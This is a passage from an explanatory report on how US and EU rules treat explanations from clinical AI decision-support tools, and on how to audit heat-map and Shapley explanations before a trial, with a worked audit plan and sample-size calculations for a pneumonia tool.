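The 2022 column overstates the change for simple risk scores. In a webinar that October, FDA officials said a separate policy already spared simple calculations used routinely in clinical practice, such as scores from clinical guidelines.

In 2022, FDA justified its stricter view by arguing that clinicians may be more likely to accept a tool's output without considering other information when it gives a single answer rather than a list. The new guidance omits this argument, which experiments don't clearly support. In the sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, physicians chose optimal treatments more often with a single recommendation than with a list of options to avoid. In the radiology trial by Spitzer and colleagues, ranked lists made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions. Neither result shows that a single answer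 is safe. Under the new policy, someone still has to decide whether only one antibiotic is appropriate, and the tool may get that wrong.

FDA also stopped considering urgency under the third condition, but still considers it under the fourth, as it did in 2022. It loosened its reading of the second condition, so medical information no longer has to be the kind that clinicians normally discuss with each other or with patients, as long as accepted sources support its relevance and users can understand it in context.

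The changes to the fourth condition are smaller but bear directly on explanations. In 2022, FDA recommended a summary of the "logic or methods" behind the recommendations. It now recommends a summary of the general approach, which "could include" the logic or methods, at a level of detail that suits the user. It also advises developers to avoid overloading clinicians and to put the information most relevant to the decision first. At FDA's March 2026 town hall, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, an official said the recommendations on this condition had not fundamentally changed. That seems fair, because the guidance still covers inputs, data and validation results. But a developer whose summary of the approach says only that the tool uses machine learning now has a stronger argument that the summary is sufficient.

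### When an explanation takes the place of a review

Whether FDA considers a tool a device can depend on how well the tool is explained to users. In one of FDA's examples, a tool uses a patient's records and latest mammography report to list options for follow-up. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and tells users what it is for and how it performed overall. FDA says it is a device because clinicians cannot tell which inputs it considers, whether the developer tested it on independent data, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

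If the developer supplied all of that, the tool would apparently qualify for the exemption and FDA would not review it before sale, even though the algorithm and its accuracy would be the same. Physicians would see a fuller explanation with advice that no regulator had checked. DocNotes' *Clinical Decision Support* (2026), a blog post on the revision, objects that software can now do more without oversight as long as it "explains itself well enough," although explanations vary in quality and automation bias is real.

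The experiments make this a serious concern. In the CORA study, physicians resisted wrong advice much less often when they thought a citation supported it, although the study could not establish that the citation was the cause. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, people used the underlying evidence less often when they also had a written explanation. The fourth condition requires a developer to intend to enable an independent review, but it doesn't require evidence that physicians carry one out.

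The concern is limited because an explanation cannot exempt a tool from FDA review if the tool reads scans or supports urgent decisions, which include many of the most dangerous uses. FDA review is also not always demanding, since manufacturers often obtain clearance without a clinical trial. A hospital can still test an exempt tool locally, and if the developer follows FDA's recommendations, the hospital can compare its results with those of any earlier studies.

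### A guideline or a black box

Defenders of the exemption can reply that a reviewable basis is different from a post hoc explanation. If the antibiotic tool cites a guideline and shows which of the patient's details match the guideline's criteria, a physician can work through the same steps and reach her own conclusion without knowing how the software works. A list of Shapley scores shows her what influenced a model but doesn't let her derive the recommendation herself.

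This is a good reason to exempt some tools, and it applies to several of FDA's examples. One tool lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease from practice guidelines, shows how the patient's information matches the criteria for each, and indicates any missing data. Another recommends chemotherapy drugs from a database of clinical studies, gives physicians the full study reports, and identifies the studies that most closely match the patient. A similar tool for depression fails the fourth condition because it doesn't provide the reports or identify the closest matches.

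But FDA does not limit the exemption to tools of this kind. At the 2022 webinar, Brendan O'Leary, then acting director of its digital health center, said that even algorithms based on deep neural networks could qualify. He said that for machine learning, the basis could include how the developer trained the algorithm and on which populations. At the 2026 town hall, an official said that software using a large language model may qualify if it sufficiently enables professionals to review the basis for its recommendations.

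FDA's test is therefore whether the intended user can review the basis for a recommendation, not whether the model is interpretable. For a black box, this test combines two kinds of information. From a description of the training data and validation results, a physician can learn whether the tool is likely to work for patients like hers, but not why it recommended a particular drug for this one. A list of the most influential variables is more specific to the patient, but it would usually come from a post hoc method that may misrepresent the model. FDA criticized the mammography tool for not disclosing such variables, but its guidance doesn't recommend checking that the disclosed variables are the right ones.

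A stricter rule could require that the sources and patient data be enough to justify the recommendation without the model. The guideline tool would pass, and so might a language model that quoted a relevant passage accurately. A neural network that gave only a list of influential factors would fail. The drawback is that more black-box tools, including some that work well, would need FDA review.

### The US rule on information about predictive tools

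A separate US rule from ASTP/ONC, the federal health-IT office, requires information about a predictive tool as a whole, but not an explanation of each recommendation. The office runs a voluntary certification program for software such as electronic health records. Certification lets products qualify for incentives in federal programs.

Developers that supply predictive tools as part of certified software must disclose details called source attributes, often known as a model card. When the office finalized the rule in 2023, Healthcare Dive reported that users should be able to see how to use a tool, its known risks and how the developer maintains it. Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification* adds that the disclosures cover how developers built, trained and validated their tools. The requirement took effect at the start of 2025.

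ASTP/ONC now wants to withdraw the model-card requirements. Its *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025) announced a proposed rule, HTI-5, on December 22, 2025, and comments closed on February 27, 2026. The rule would remove 34 of the 60 criteria in the Health IT Certification Program and revise seven. One revision would remove the model-card requirements entirely, and Holland & Knight (2026) report that this would happen as soon as the office published a final rule. In late August 2026, ASTP/ONC still described HTI-5 as a proposal. The requirement described in Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) remains in force until the rule is final.

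The office's reasons include a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. Usefulness at the bedside is too narrow a test, because even if few clinicians read model cards, hospitals can use them before buying a tool, for instance to check whether its validation included patients like theirs. The FDA exemption would also have trouble meeting that test, since experiments have not consistently shown that explanations help clinicians reject bad advice. If HTI-5 became final, the developer of an exempt antibiotic tool could still follow FDA's recommendation to describe its validation, but the certification program would no longer require a model card.

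### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs assessment by an outside body. EU device law generally requires this assessment for software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The pneumonia tool would therefore be high-risk, and the antibiotic tool probably would be too, however good its explanations were.

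Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organizations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. Because of the phrase "where applicable", a manufacturer could argue that clear instructions and accuracy figures are enough without an explanation for each patient.

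Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to interpret its output correctly, disregard or override it, and remain aware of automation bias. But a physician who knows about automation bias can still fail to recognize a wrong recommendation.

Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. The organization that made the decision must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers uses listed in Annex III, not systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices, so the woman with pneumonia could not use it to demand an explanation of an ordinary diagnostic tool's 82% estimate. Annex III does list emergency triage systems, so she might be able to use the right if a hospital relied on one to give her low priority and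 she believed that this had harmed her health.

The Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on July 27, 2026, delayed these high-risk duties. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for the uses in Annex III and August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In December 2025, the European Commission separately proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where Articles 13 and 14 would not apply directly.

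### Whether the laws require tests of explanations

None of these provisions expressly requires anyone to test an explanation's fidelity or its effect on users. Reporting guidelines and an evaluation framework proposed by FDA scientists could encourage such tests, but they are not law.

FDA comes closest to addressing the effect on users. Since 2022, its guidance has included the same sentence telling developers that they may "in some cases" need usability testing to find out whether they meet the fourth condition. At the 2026 town hall, an official said that FDA had no specific recommendations on what kind of testing would show whether a product meets the condition, but might request information about it if the product's status was in question. A developer could therefore ask ten physicians whether they understood the antibiotic tool's citations and never test whether they rejected a wrong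 antibiotic.

The AI Act comes closer to requiring a planned audit. Article 9 requires developers to test high-risk systems before sale, against metrics and thresholds defined in advance, but it doesn't mention explanations. A developer that identified misleading heat maps as a risk could set a minimum rate at which physicians must resist wrong advice. But the article's wording doesn't clearly rule out setting thresholds only for the model's accuracy.

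## Planning an audit of explanations before a trial begins

Investigators can test explanations before a trial even if no law requires it, but they have to decide what to measure. In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) proposed four criteria for the explanations that AI medical devices display: consistency, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness. The researchers work at the FDA, but the journal version (2026) carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the agency's views or policy.

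### How auditors would measure the four criteria

Consistency is how similar an explanation stays when the input changes slightly, for example through added noise or a small rotation caused by the patient moving. An auditor makes the change, generates the heat map again, and compares the two maps pixel by pixel or by how much their highlighted areas overlap. The auditor can use the same overlap score to measure plausibility, by comparing a heat map with a region that an expert has marked.

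Lago and colleagues list fidelity tests that other researchers developed, including weight scrambling and deletion. Another option is the white box check, which applies the explanation method to a model whose workings are known, such as a decision tree. This shows whether the method can explain a model accurately, but a method that passes may still fail on the neural network in the trial.

An explanation is useful if it helps clinicians do their task. The researchers suggest having medical professionals perform the task with and without the explanation, and counting it as useful if they do better or finish sooner with it. Speed is a risky measure, because a physician who accepts wrong advice without checking it also finishes sooner.

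| Criterion | What the auditor compares | What the test needs |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Explanations before and after a small change to the input | The model |
| Plausibility | The explanation and an expert's annotation | Stored explanations, and clinicians to annotate cases |
| Fidelity | The explanation and the model's response to a change | The model, and for some tests its weights |
| Usefulness | Decisions with and without the explanation | Clinicians making decisions |

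### The mammography demonstration

Lago and colleagues tried three of the criteria on 150 computer-generated mammograms, half of which contained one lesion. Because the images were synthetic, the researchers knew exactly where each lesion was and didn't need radiologists to outline it. They trained a detection network on lesions with a 7 mm radius and tested it on 5 mm lesions so that its performance would vary.

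They compared two kinds of heat map. Ablation CAM removes parts of the network one at a time and measures how much each contributed to the output. Eigen CAM extracts the main patterns in the network's feature maps.

When the researchers lowered the simulated X-ray dose or rotated the image, the heat maps changed notably while the network's accuracy stayed stable. A physician could therefore see a different explanation for effectively the same image and prediction. But the published example rotates the image by 50 degrees, far more than a patient would normally move, so a protocol would need more realistic changes to the image.

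Ablation CAM matched the lesions significantly better than Eigen CAM, and it also did better on fidelity. Covering the region that Ablation CAM ranked highest made the network less accurate, while covering Eigen CAM's top region did not, which suggests that the network's accuracy didn't depend on that region.

The researchers' other sign of fidelity, a large change in the map after someone covers its warmest region, is less convincing. In one of their examples, the map changes greatly but the prediction stays the same. They interpret this as higher fidelity, but the unchanged prediction suggests that the network could do without the highlighted region. A protocol should therefore specify which result counts as a pass. In the journal version, the researchers also acknowledge that altering an image can reduce accuracy for several reasons, so a drop doesn't prove that the map highlighted what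 the network relied on.

No clinicians took part, so the demonstration did not measure usefulness. Lago and colleagues propose testing consistency first, then plausibility, then fidelity, and asking clinicians to evaluate only the explanations that pass all three. This saves clinicians' time, but it could discard the most informative maps. The researchers describe a map that highlights patient information in the background of an image because a flawed model used that information. Such a map would fail the plausibility test before anyone discovered that it was faithful. It is safer to test both plausibility and fidelity and investigate when the results disagree.

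### What a protocol can fix and what it cannot

The framework leaves pass marks to developers, who Lago and colleagues say must define and justify them separately for each application. A protocol can fix these marks and most other audit choices before anyone sees a result.

| Decision | What can happen if the protocol leaves it open |
|---|---|
| Versions of the model and the explanation software | The results describe a product that no clinician in the trial used |
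| Settings, such as the cutoff for a "warm" area | The team picks the cutoff with the best overlap |
| Sample of cases | Cases in which the model was wrong drop out |
| Reference annotations | Radiologists who have seen the heat map draw outlines to match it |
| Changes to the input | The team makes a change so slight that any map would survive it |
| Thresholds | Any result can count as a pass |
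| Analysts | The developer judges its own product |
| Action on failure | A heat map that failed stays on the screen |

Even a threshold fixed in advance can be meaningless if the explanations cannot fail it. *Explainability in action*, a comparison of explanation methods on tables of health data, reported a perfect fidelity score of 1.000 for Shapley values on every dataset. For models made of decision trees, the standard computation makes Shapley values add up exactly to the model's output, so they could not have scored lower. A protocol that required a fidelity of at least 0.9 on that measure would therefore not test these explanations.

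More informative tests are easy to specify in a protocol, including how many samples to test and how much of the input to remove. *Neuro-semantic graph fusion for explainable depression risk trajectory mapping* computed Shapley values for the words in people's posts, then swapped synonyms and reordered words in 100 posts to see whether the values changed. It also removed the one, three, five and ten highest-ranked words and found that the drop in the model's confidence correlated strongly with the words' Shapley values (r = 0.89). For images, *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a review of 124 studies, recommends removing the highest-ranked regions in five to ten steps.

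An audit plan can't list faults that nobody has thought of. Before the COVID-19 work by DeGrave and colleagues, few teams would have planned to swap the letters that mark the left and right sides of an X-ray. To find such faults, reviewers have to look through explanations for anything odd. If enough people look at enough explanations, some patterns will appear by chance, so the trial report should label these findings exploratory.

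The protocol can still specify who will search, which cases they will examine and for how long. It can also keep some cases sealed. Suppose a reviewer notices that many warm areas on the heatmaps fall on pacemakers. She writes down a test, which is to cover the pacemaker and measure the change in the model's estimate, and only then opens the sealed cases to run it. Although the protocol did not anticipate her suspicion, she tests it on fresh data with a method she could not adjust to fit the result.

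### Proprietary models and updates

Under SPIRIT-AI, described by Cruz Rivera and colleagues, a protocol should state whether and how others can access the AI system or its code, including any restrictions. Manufacturers may refuse to share a model's weights, but much of an audit can be done without them. If the team can submit altered X-rays and get back a probability and a heat map, it can test consistency and the effect of covering regions of the image. Only tests that change the model itself, such as scrambling its weights, need deeper access. The manufacturer could run those tests while an independent analyst watched, or a laboratory could run them under a confidentiality agreement.

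If the manufacturer won't process altered images, the team can still compare stored heat maps with radiologists' outlines and test how physicians respond to the maps. The license shouldn't let the manufacturer block publication of a failure, and the protocol should disclose any such restriction.

SPIRIT-AI recommends that trial protocols state the algorithm's version, whether earlier studies used the same one, and what has changed since. The simplest way to handle updates is to freeze the model and the explanation software until the trial ends. If a safety problem forces an update, the team can rerun the technical tests on the same cases before physicians see the new version, and report physicians' decisions separately for each version. Checking accuracy alone isn't enough, because Arun and colleagues found that retraining can also change the heat maps.

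A tool that runs on the manufacturer's servers could change without the hospital's knowledge. To detect this, the team could submit the same 20 X-rays every week and compare the outputs and maps with stored copies. This is harder with language models, which may word their answers differently each time they are given the same case, so the team would first have to run the same cases repeatedly to learn how much variation is normal.

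### A model audit plan for the pneumonia tool

Suppose three hospitals want to test the pneumonia tool with emergency physicians, and the tool will show a Grad-CAM heat map beside each estimate. The numbers in this plan are invented, and a real team would have to justify its own.

The protocol specifies version 4.2 of the tool and the network layer that Grad-CAM uses, and it defines the "warm area" as the warmest 10% of the image. The team will audit 300 stored X-rays that the manufacturer did not use for training, 200 on which the tool was right and 100 on which it was wrong. If the tool is wrong in 10% of cases, the team will have to run it on about 1,000 X-rays with an established diagnosis to find those 100. The team will seal another 300 X-rays, chosen in the same way. Two radiologists will outline any pneumonia before they see the maps, and a third will settle disagreements. A statistician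 with no ties to the manufacturer will do the analysis.

| Criterion | Test | Pass mark | Action on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Brighten each X-ray by 5%, then separately rotate it by 3 degrees, and compare the warm areas | Median overlap (IoU) of at least 0.7 after each change, and below 0.4 between different patients | Leave the map out of the trial |
| Plausibility | Check whether the warmest point lies inside the radiologists' outline, and compare with one fixed picture used for every patient | None | Send every miss to the exploratory review |
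| Fidelity | Cover the warm area, then an equally large random area of lung, and compare the falls in the estimate | The warm area matters more in at least 80% of X-rays that the tool classed as pneumonia | Leave the map out of the trial |
| Usefulness | Randomize physicians to see the same advice with or without the map | The 95% confidence interval rules out a fall in resistance of 15 points or more | Show the advice without the map |

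The 0.7 threshold for consistency corresponds to a visible shift in the map. If a square warm area moves sideways by a sixth of its width, the IoU is 0.71. The team also compares maps between patients, because a map that looked the same for everyone would be perfectly consistent. The team excludes any X-ray whose estimate moves by more than five percentage points after the change, because a faithful map may need to change when the output does.

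Plausibility has no pass mark because an implausible heat map may reveal that the tool relies on a shortcut. If its warmest point fell on a chest drain, the team would cover the drain in the image and run the tool again to see whether the output changed.

A map that marked areas at random would succeed on the fidelity test about half the time, so requiring 80% is demanding but doesn't require perfection. The team covers each area in two ways, with a blurred copy of the surrounding tissue and with lung from another X-ray, and the map must pass with both. The team also reports results separately for patients with pneumonia in both lungs, since covering one lung may change little.

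If the tool also displayed a ranked list of factors, the same team could test the list by setting C-reactive protein to a normal value and checking whether the estimate fell more for patients whose lists gave C-reactive protein a high score.

### How many decisions the comparison needs

In the usefulness test, physicians commit to a diagnosis, see the tool's advice, and then make a final decision. Both groups see the same cases and advice, some of it known to be wrong, so any systematic difference between them comes from the heat map. The main outcome is resistance to wrong advice. The protocol also includes adoption of correct advice as an outcome, since physicians could resist all wrong advice by ignoring the tool.

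Trial planners have good reason to name resistance to incorrect recommendations as an outcome instead of relying on overall accuracy. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found that clinicians often could not reliably tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones, and that explanations occasionally made them accept more incorrect ones. Such a test can be planned before a trial begins. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an experiment with dermatologists, varied whether the AI's advice was correct, and its investigators registered it in advance.

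Resistance depends only on decisions in which the physician was first right and the AI wrong. Suppose resistance is 65% without the heat map and the team wants to detect a fall to 50%. The number of relevant decisions needed in each group, or arm, is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.65 and p₂ is 0.50. The value of z₁ is 1.96, for a two-sided test at the 5% significance level, and z₂ is 0.84, for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. So

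n = 7.85 × (0.2275 + 0.25) / 0.0225 ≈ 167

This calculation assumes that all the decisions are independent. But a physician who defers to the AI once will probably do so again, and Nicolson and colleagues found that sonographers varied widely in how they responded to explanations. Investigators allow for this by multiplying the sample size by a design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of relevant decisions per physician and ρ is how strongly one physician's decisions resemble each other. With five decisions per physician and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1.4, which raises the number of decisions needed from 167 to 234.

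If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases and physicians working alone are right in 70% of those, only 7% of decisions count toward resistance. The trial would then need 234 / 0.07, or 3,343, decisions per arm. Including more cases with wrong advice sharply reduces that number.

| Cases with wrong advice | Decisions that count | Decisions needed per arm | Cases per physician (47 physicians per arm) |
|---|---|---|---|
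| 10% | 7% | 3,343 | about 71 |
| 30% | 21% | 1,115 | about 24 |
| 50% | 35% | 669 | about 14 |

To detect a smaller effect, such as a fall from 65% to 60%, the team would need far more relevant decisions, at 1,468 per arm even before applying the design effect.

The same sample size is also large enough for the pass mark in the audit plan. If resistance were 65% in both arms, the confidence interval around the difference would extend about 10 points either way, which would rule out a 15-point fall. With the equivalent of only 50 independent decisions per arm, the interval would extend about 19 points, and the map would fail even if it did no harm. Under this rule, a team can't declare the map safe just because a tiny experiment found no significant difference.

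The experiment would be less informative about adoption, which can be measured only when the AI is right and the physician's initial answer is wrong. If half the advice is wrong and physicians initially err in 30% of the cases where the AI is right, only about 100 decisions per arm would meet both conditions. If adoption were 50% without the map, the team could reliably detect only a rise of about 22 percentage points or more.

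Existing simulations can be too small to answer such questions. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, the AI's suggestion was wrong in 51 of 140 assisted consultations, and physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of those 51 (56.9%). Without assistance, physicians made the error that the hidden AI would have suggested in 19 of 47 consultations (40.4%). The 16.5-point difference was not statistically significant. By the formula, detecting a difference that large requires about 140 consultations per arm in which the AI is wrong, before allowing for clustering. That is nearly three times as many as the study had.

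### Planted errors and the limits of simulation

Raising the share of wrong advice to 50% means deliberately giving physicians bad recommendations. This would be unacceptable in patient care because physicians often follow wrong advice, and a patient could go without needed antibiotics as a result. Asking physicians for consent wouldn't solve the problem, since telling them which advice was wrong would ruin the test. In a live trial, investigators can only study the errors the tool makes on its own and establish the correct diagnosis afterward. If they learn that advice is wrong while the patient is still at risk, they have to intervene.

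A simulation puts no patient at risk, but researchers still have duties to the physicians who take part. Festor and colleagues told their participants at the end that the research team had invented the AI's recommendations, so that the experience would not bias the physicians' opinions of future systems. Researchers also need to check that the advice they label wrong really is wrong. Before their eye-tracking experiment, Nagendran and colleagues piloted the cases on other intensive-care doctors, who agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels.

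The team should take the audit's errors from stored cases on which the real tool failed, not invent them. Physicians then see the heat maps the tool produces when it is wrong. An invented recommendation would need an invented explanation, and physicians may react to that differently than to the tool's own explanations.

Invented explanations can also test whether physicians notice when an explanation makes no sense. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers shuffled the listed contributions in ten cases, so that factors appeared next to other factors' contributions, and did not tell the clinicians. If clinicians make much the same decisions with shuffled lists as with real ones, they are probably not using the information in the lists.

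The results of a simulation also depend on how often the advice is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. According to the review, these figures do not carry over directly to practice.

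Physicians who get wrong advice half the time might become suspicious within a few cases. Resistance could then be high in both arms, and the experiment could miss harm the heat map would cause among physicians who had come to trust a mostly accurate tool. This is a reason to use the 30% version of the design, despite its extra 446 decisions per arm, and to start with several correct recommendations.

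No mix of cases would make a simulation fully realistic. Participants don't have other patients waiting, and a session of an hour or two can't show how reliance changes over months of use or whether patients do better. A heat map that passes still needs monitoring in the trial, where the team can report both rates even if the numbers are too small to compare.

### What existing protocols plan

Real trial protocols can plan much less than this, even when the tool being tested displays explanations. FibroX is an AI tool that uses age, body mass index and routine blood tests to estimate the risk of advanced liver fibrosis (severe scarring) in adults with type 2 diabetes. It recommends ruling the condition out, testing further or referring the patient to a specialist, and it uses Shapley values to show how much each factor contributed. *An Explainable AI Tool (FibroX) for Detecting Advanced Liver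 Fibrosis in Adults* (Njei and Sidney Kanmounye, 2026) describes a pilot in which at least 36 primary care clinicians will assess simulated patients, using FibroX in one period and usual care in the other. Recruitment was expected to start in June 2026, with results in late 2027.

The protocol follows SPIRIT-AI, and its only plan for assessing the explanations is to ask users about them. Clinicians will complete a trust scale after each period. In interviews at the end, they will discuss whether they understood the Shapley values, found them useful and let them influence decisions. The protocol includes no test of whether the values are stable or match the model, and no group will see FibroX's advice without them. Its section on monitoring and auditing covers enrollment, completion, adherence to the protocol and technical problems.

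This is defensible for an unfunded pilot whose main aims are feasibility and usability, but interviews may reveal little about the quality of the explanations. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular professionals strongly supported Shapley values, and many said the explanations matched their clinical experience. One clinician approved because the top-ranked blood test was the one they would have guessed. Another said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is." The professionals' approval is evidence that the explanations were plausible, but it would have been the same if the model had worked differently.

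The FibroX pilot already has some of what a proper test needs. Each simulated patient has an established fibrosis stage, and the software records when clinicians override the advice. However, the advice appears alongside the patient's data, so clinicians give no first answer from which to calculate resistance. The team would have to collect that answer before showing the advice, and add a version of FibroX without the Shapley values.

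Even then, few decisions would count toward resistance. The protocol gives an expected total of about 1,150 paired decisions. If that means 1,150 decisions with FibroX, and clinicians made half of them without the Shapley values, there would be about 575 decisions with the values and 575 without. If FibroX were wrong in 10% of cases and clinicians alone were right in 70% of those, about 40 decisions per version would count toward resistance. If the team chose cases so that half the advice was wrong, about 200 per version would count, which is close to the 234 required.

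A technical test would be cheaper because it needs no clinicians. The developers built FibroX from decision trees, so they would probably learn nothing from checking that the contributions add up to the estimate. They could instead replace a patient's platelet count with a normal value and see whether the estimate changed as the explanation implied. They would also have to decide which explanation to test. The protocol describes ranked contributions from each factor, whereas a copy of the trial's registry entry, Veeva's *Improving liver fibrosis diagnosis in primary care using FibroX AI*, describes a one-line statement of the most influential factors. Clinicians might respond differently to the two.

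The same two researchers have also published a protocol for AIm-PBC, an explainable tool for a chronic liver disease called primary biliary cholangitis. The protocol's abstract names fairness and workflow efficiency as the secondary outcomes, neither of which assesses the explanations (Njei and Sidney Kanmounye, 2026). *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* found a similar gap in completed studies. Of the 20 studies it reviewed, only two showed explanations to the people using the tool, and neither tested whether users understood them or whether the explanations affected their decisions.

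Some protocols include plans to measure responses to wrong advice. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) is a protocol and analysis plan for a randomized trial of automation bias among physicians using ChatGPT. The trial's stated aim is to measure the extent and patterns of that bias, not the effect of adding an explanation. Another plan in the US trial registry comes closer to testing that effect, because it compares how physicians reason about deliberately flawed advice from a language model with and without extra information. Its main hypothesis is that they will reason better if they also see the model's usual accuracy and a color-coded confidence signal for each case. However, a confidence signal doesn't explain why the model gave its answer.

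The Michigan team planned to test the explanations themselves, with a registered hypothesis about heat maps and a comparison group that didn't see them. Chanda and colleagues also registered their plan for CORA, but the plan had no comparison group without citations. Both teams set out to study how clinicians respond to AI, and neither used the AI's advice in the care of real patients.
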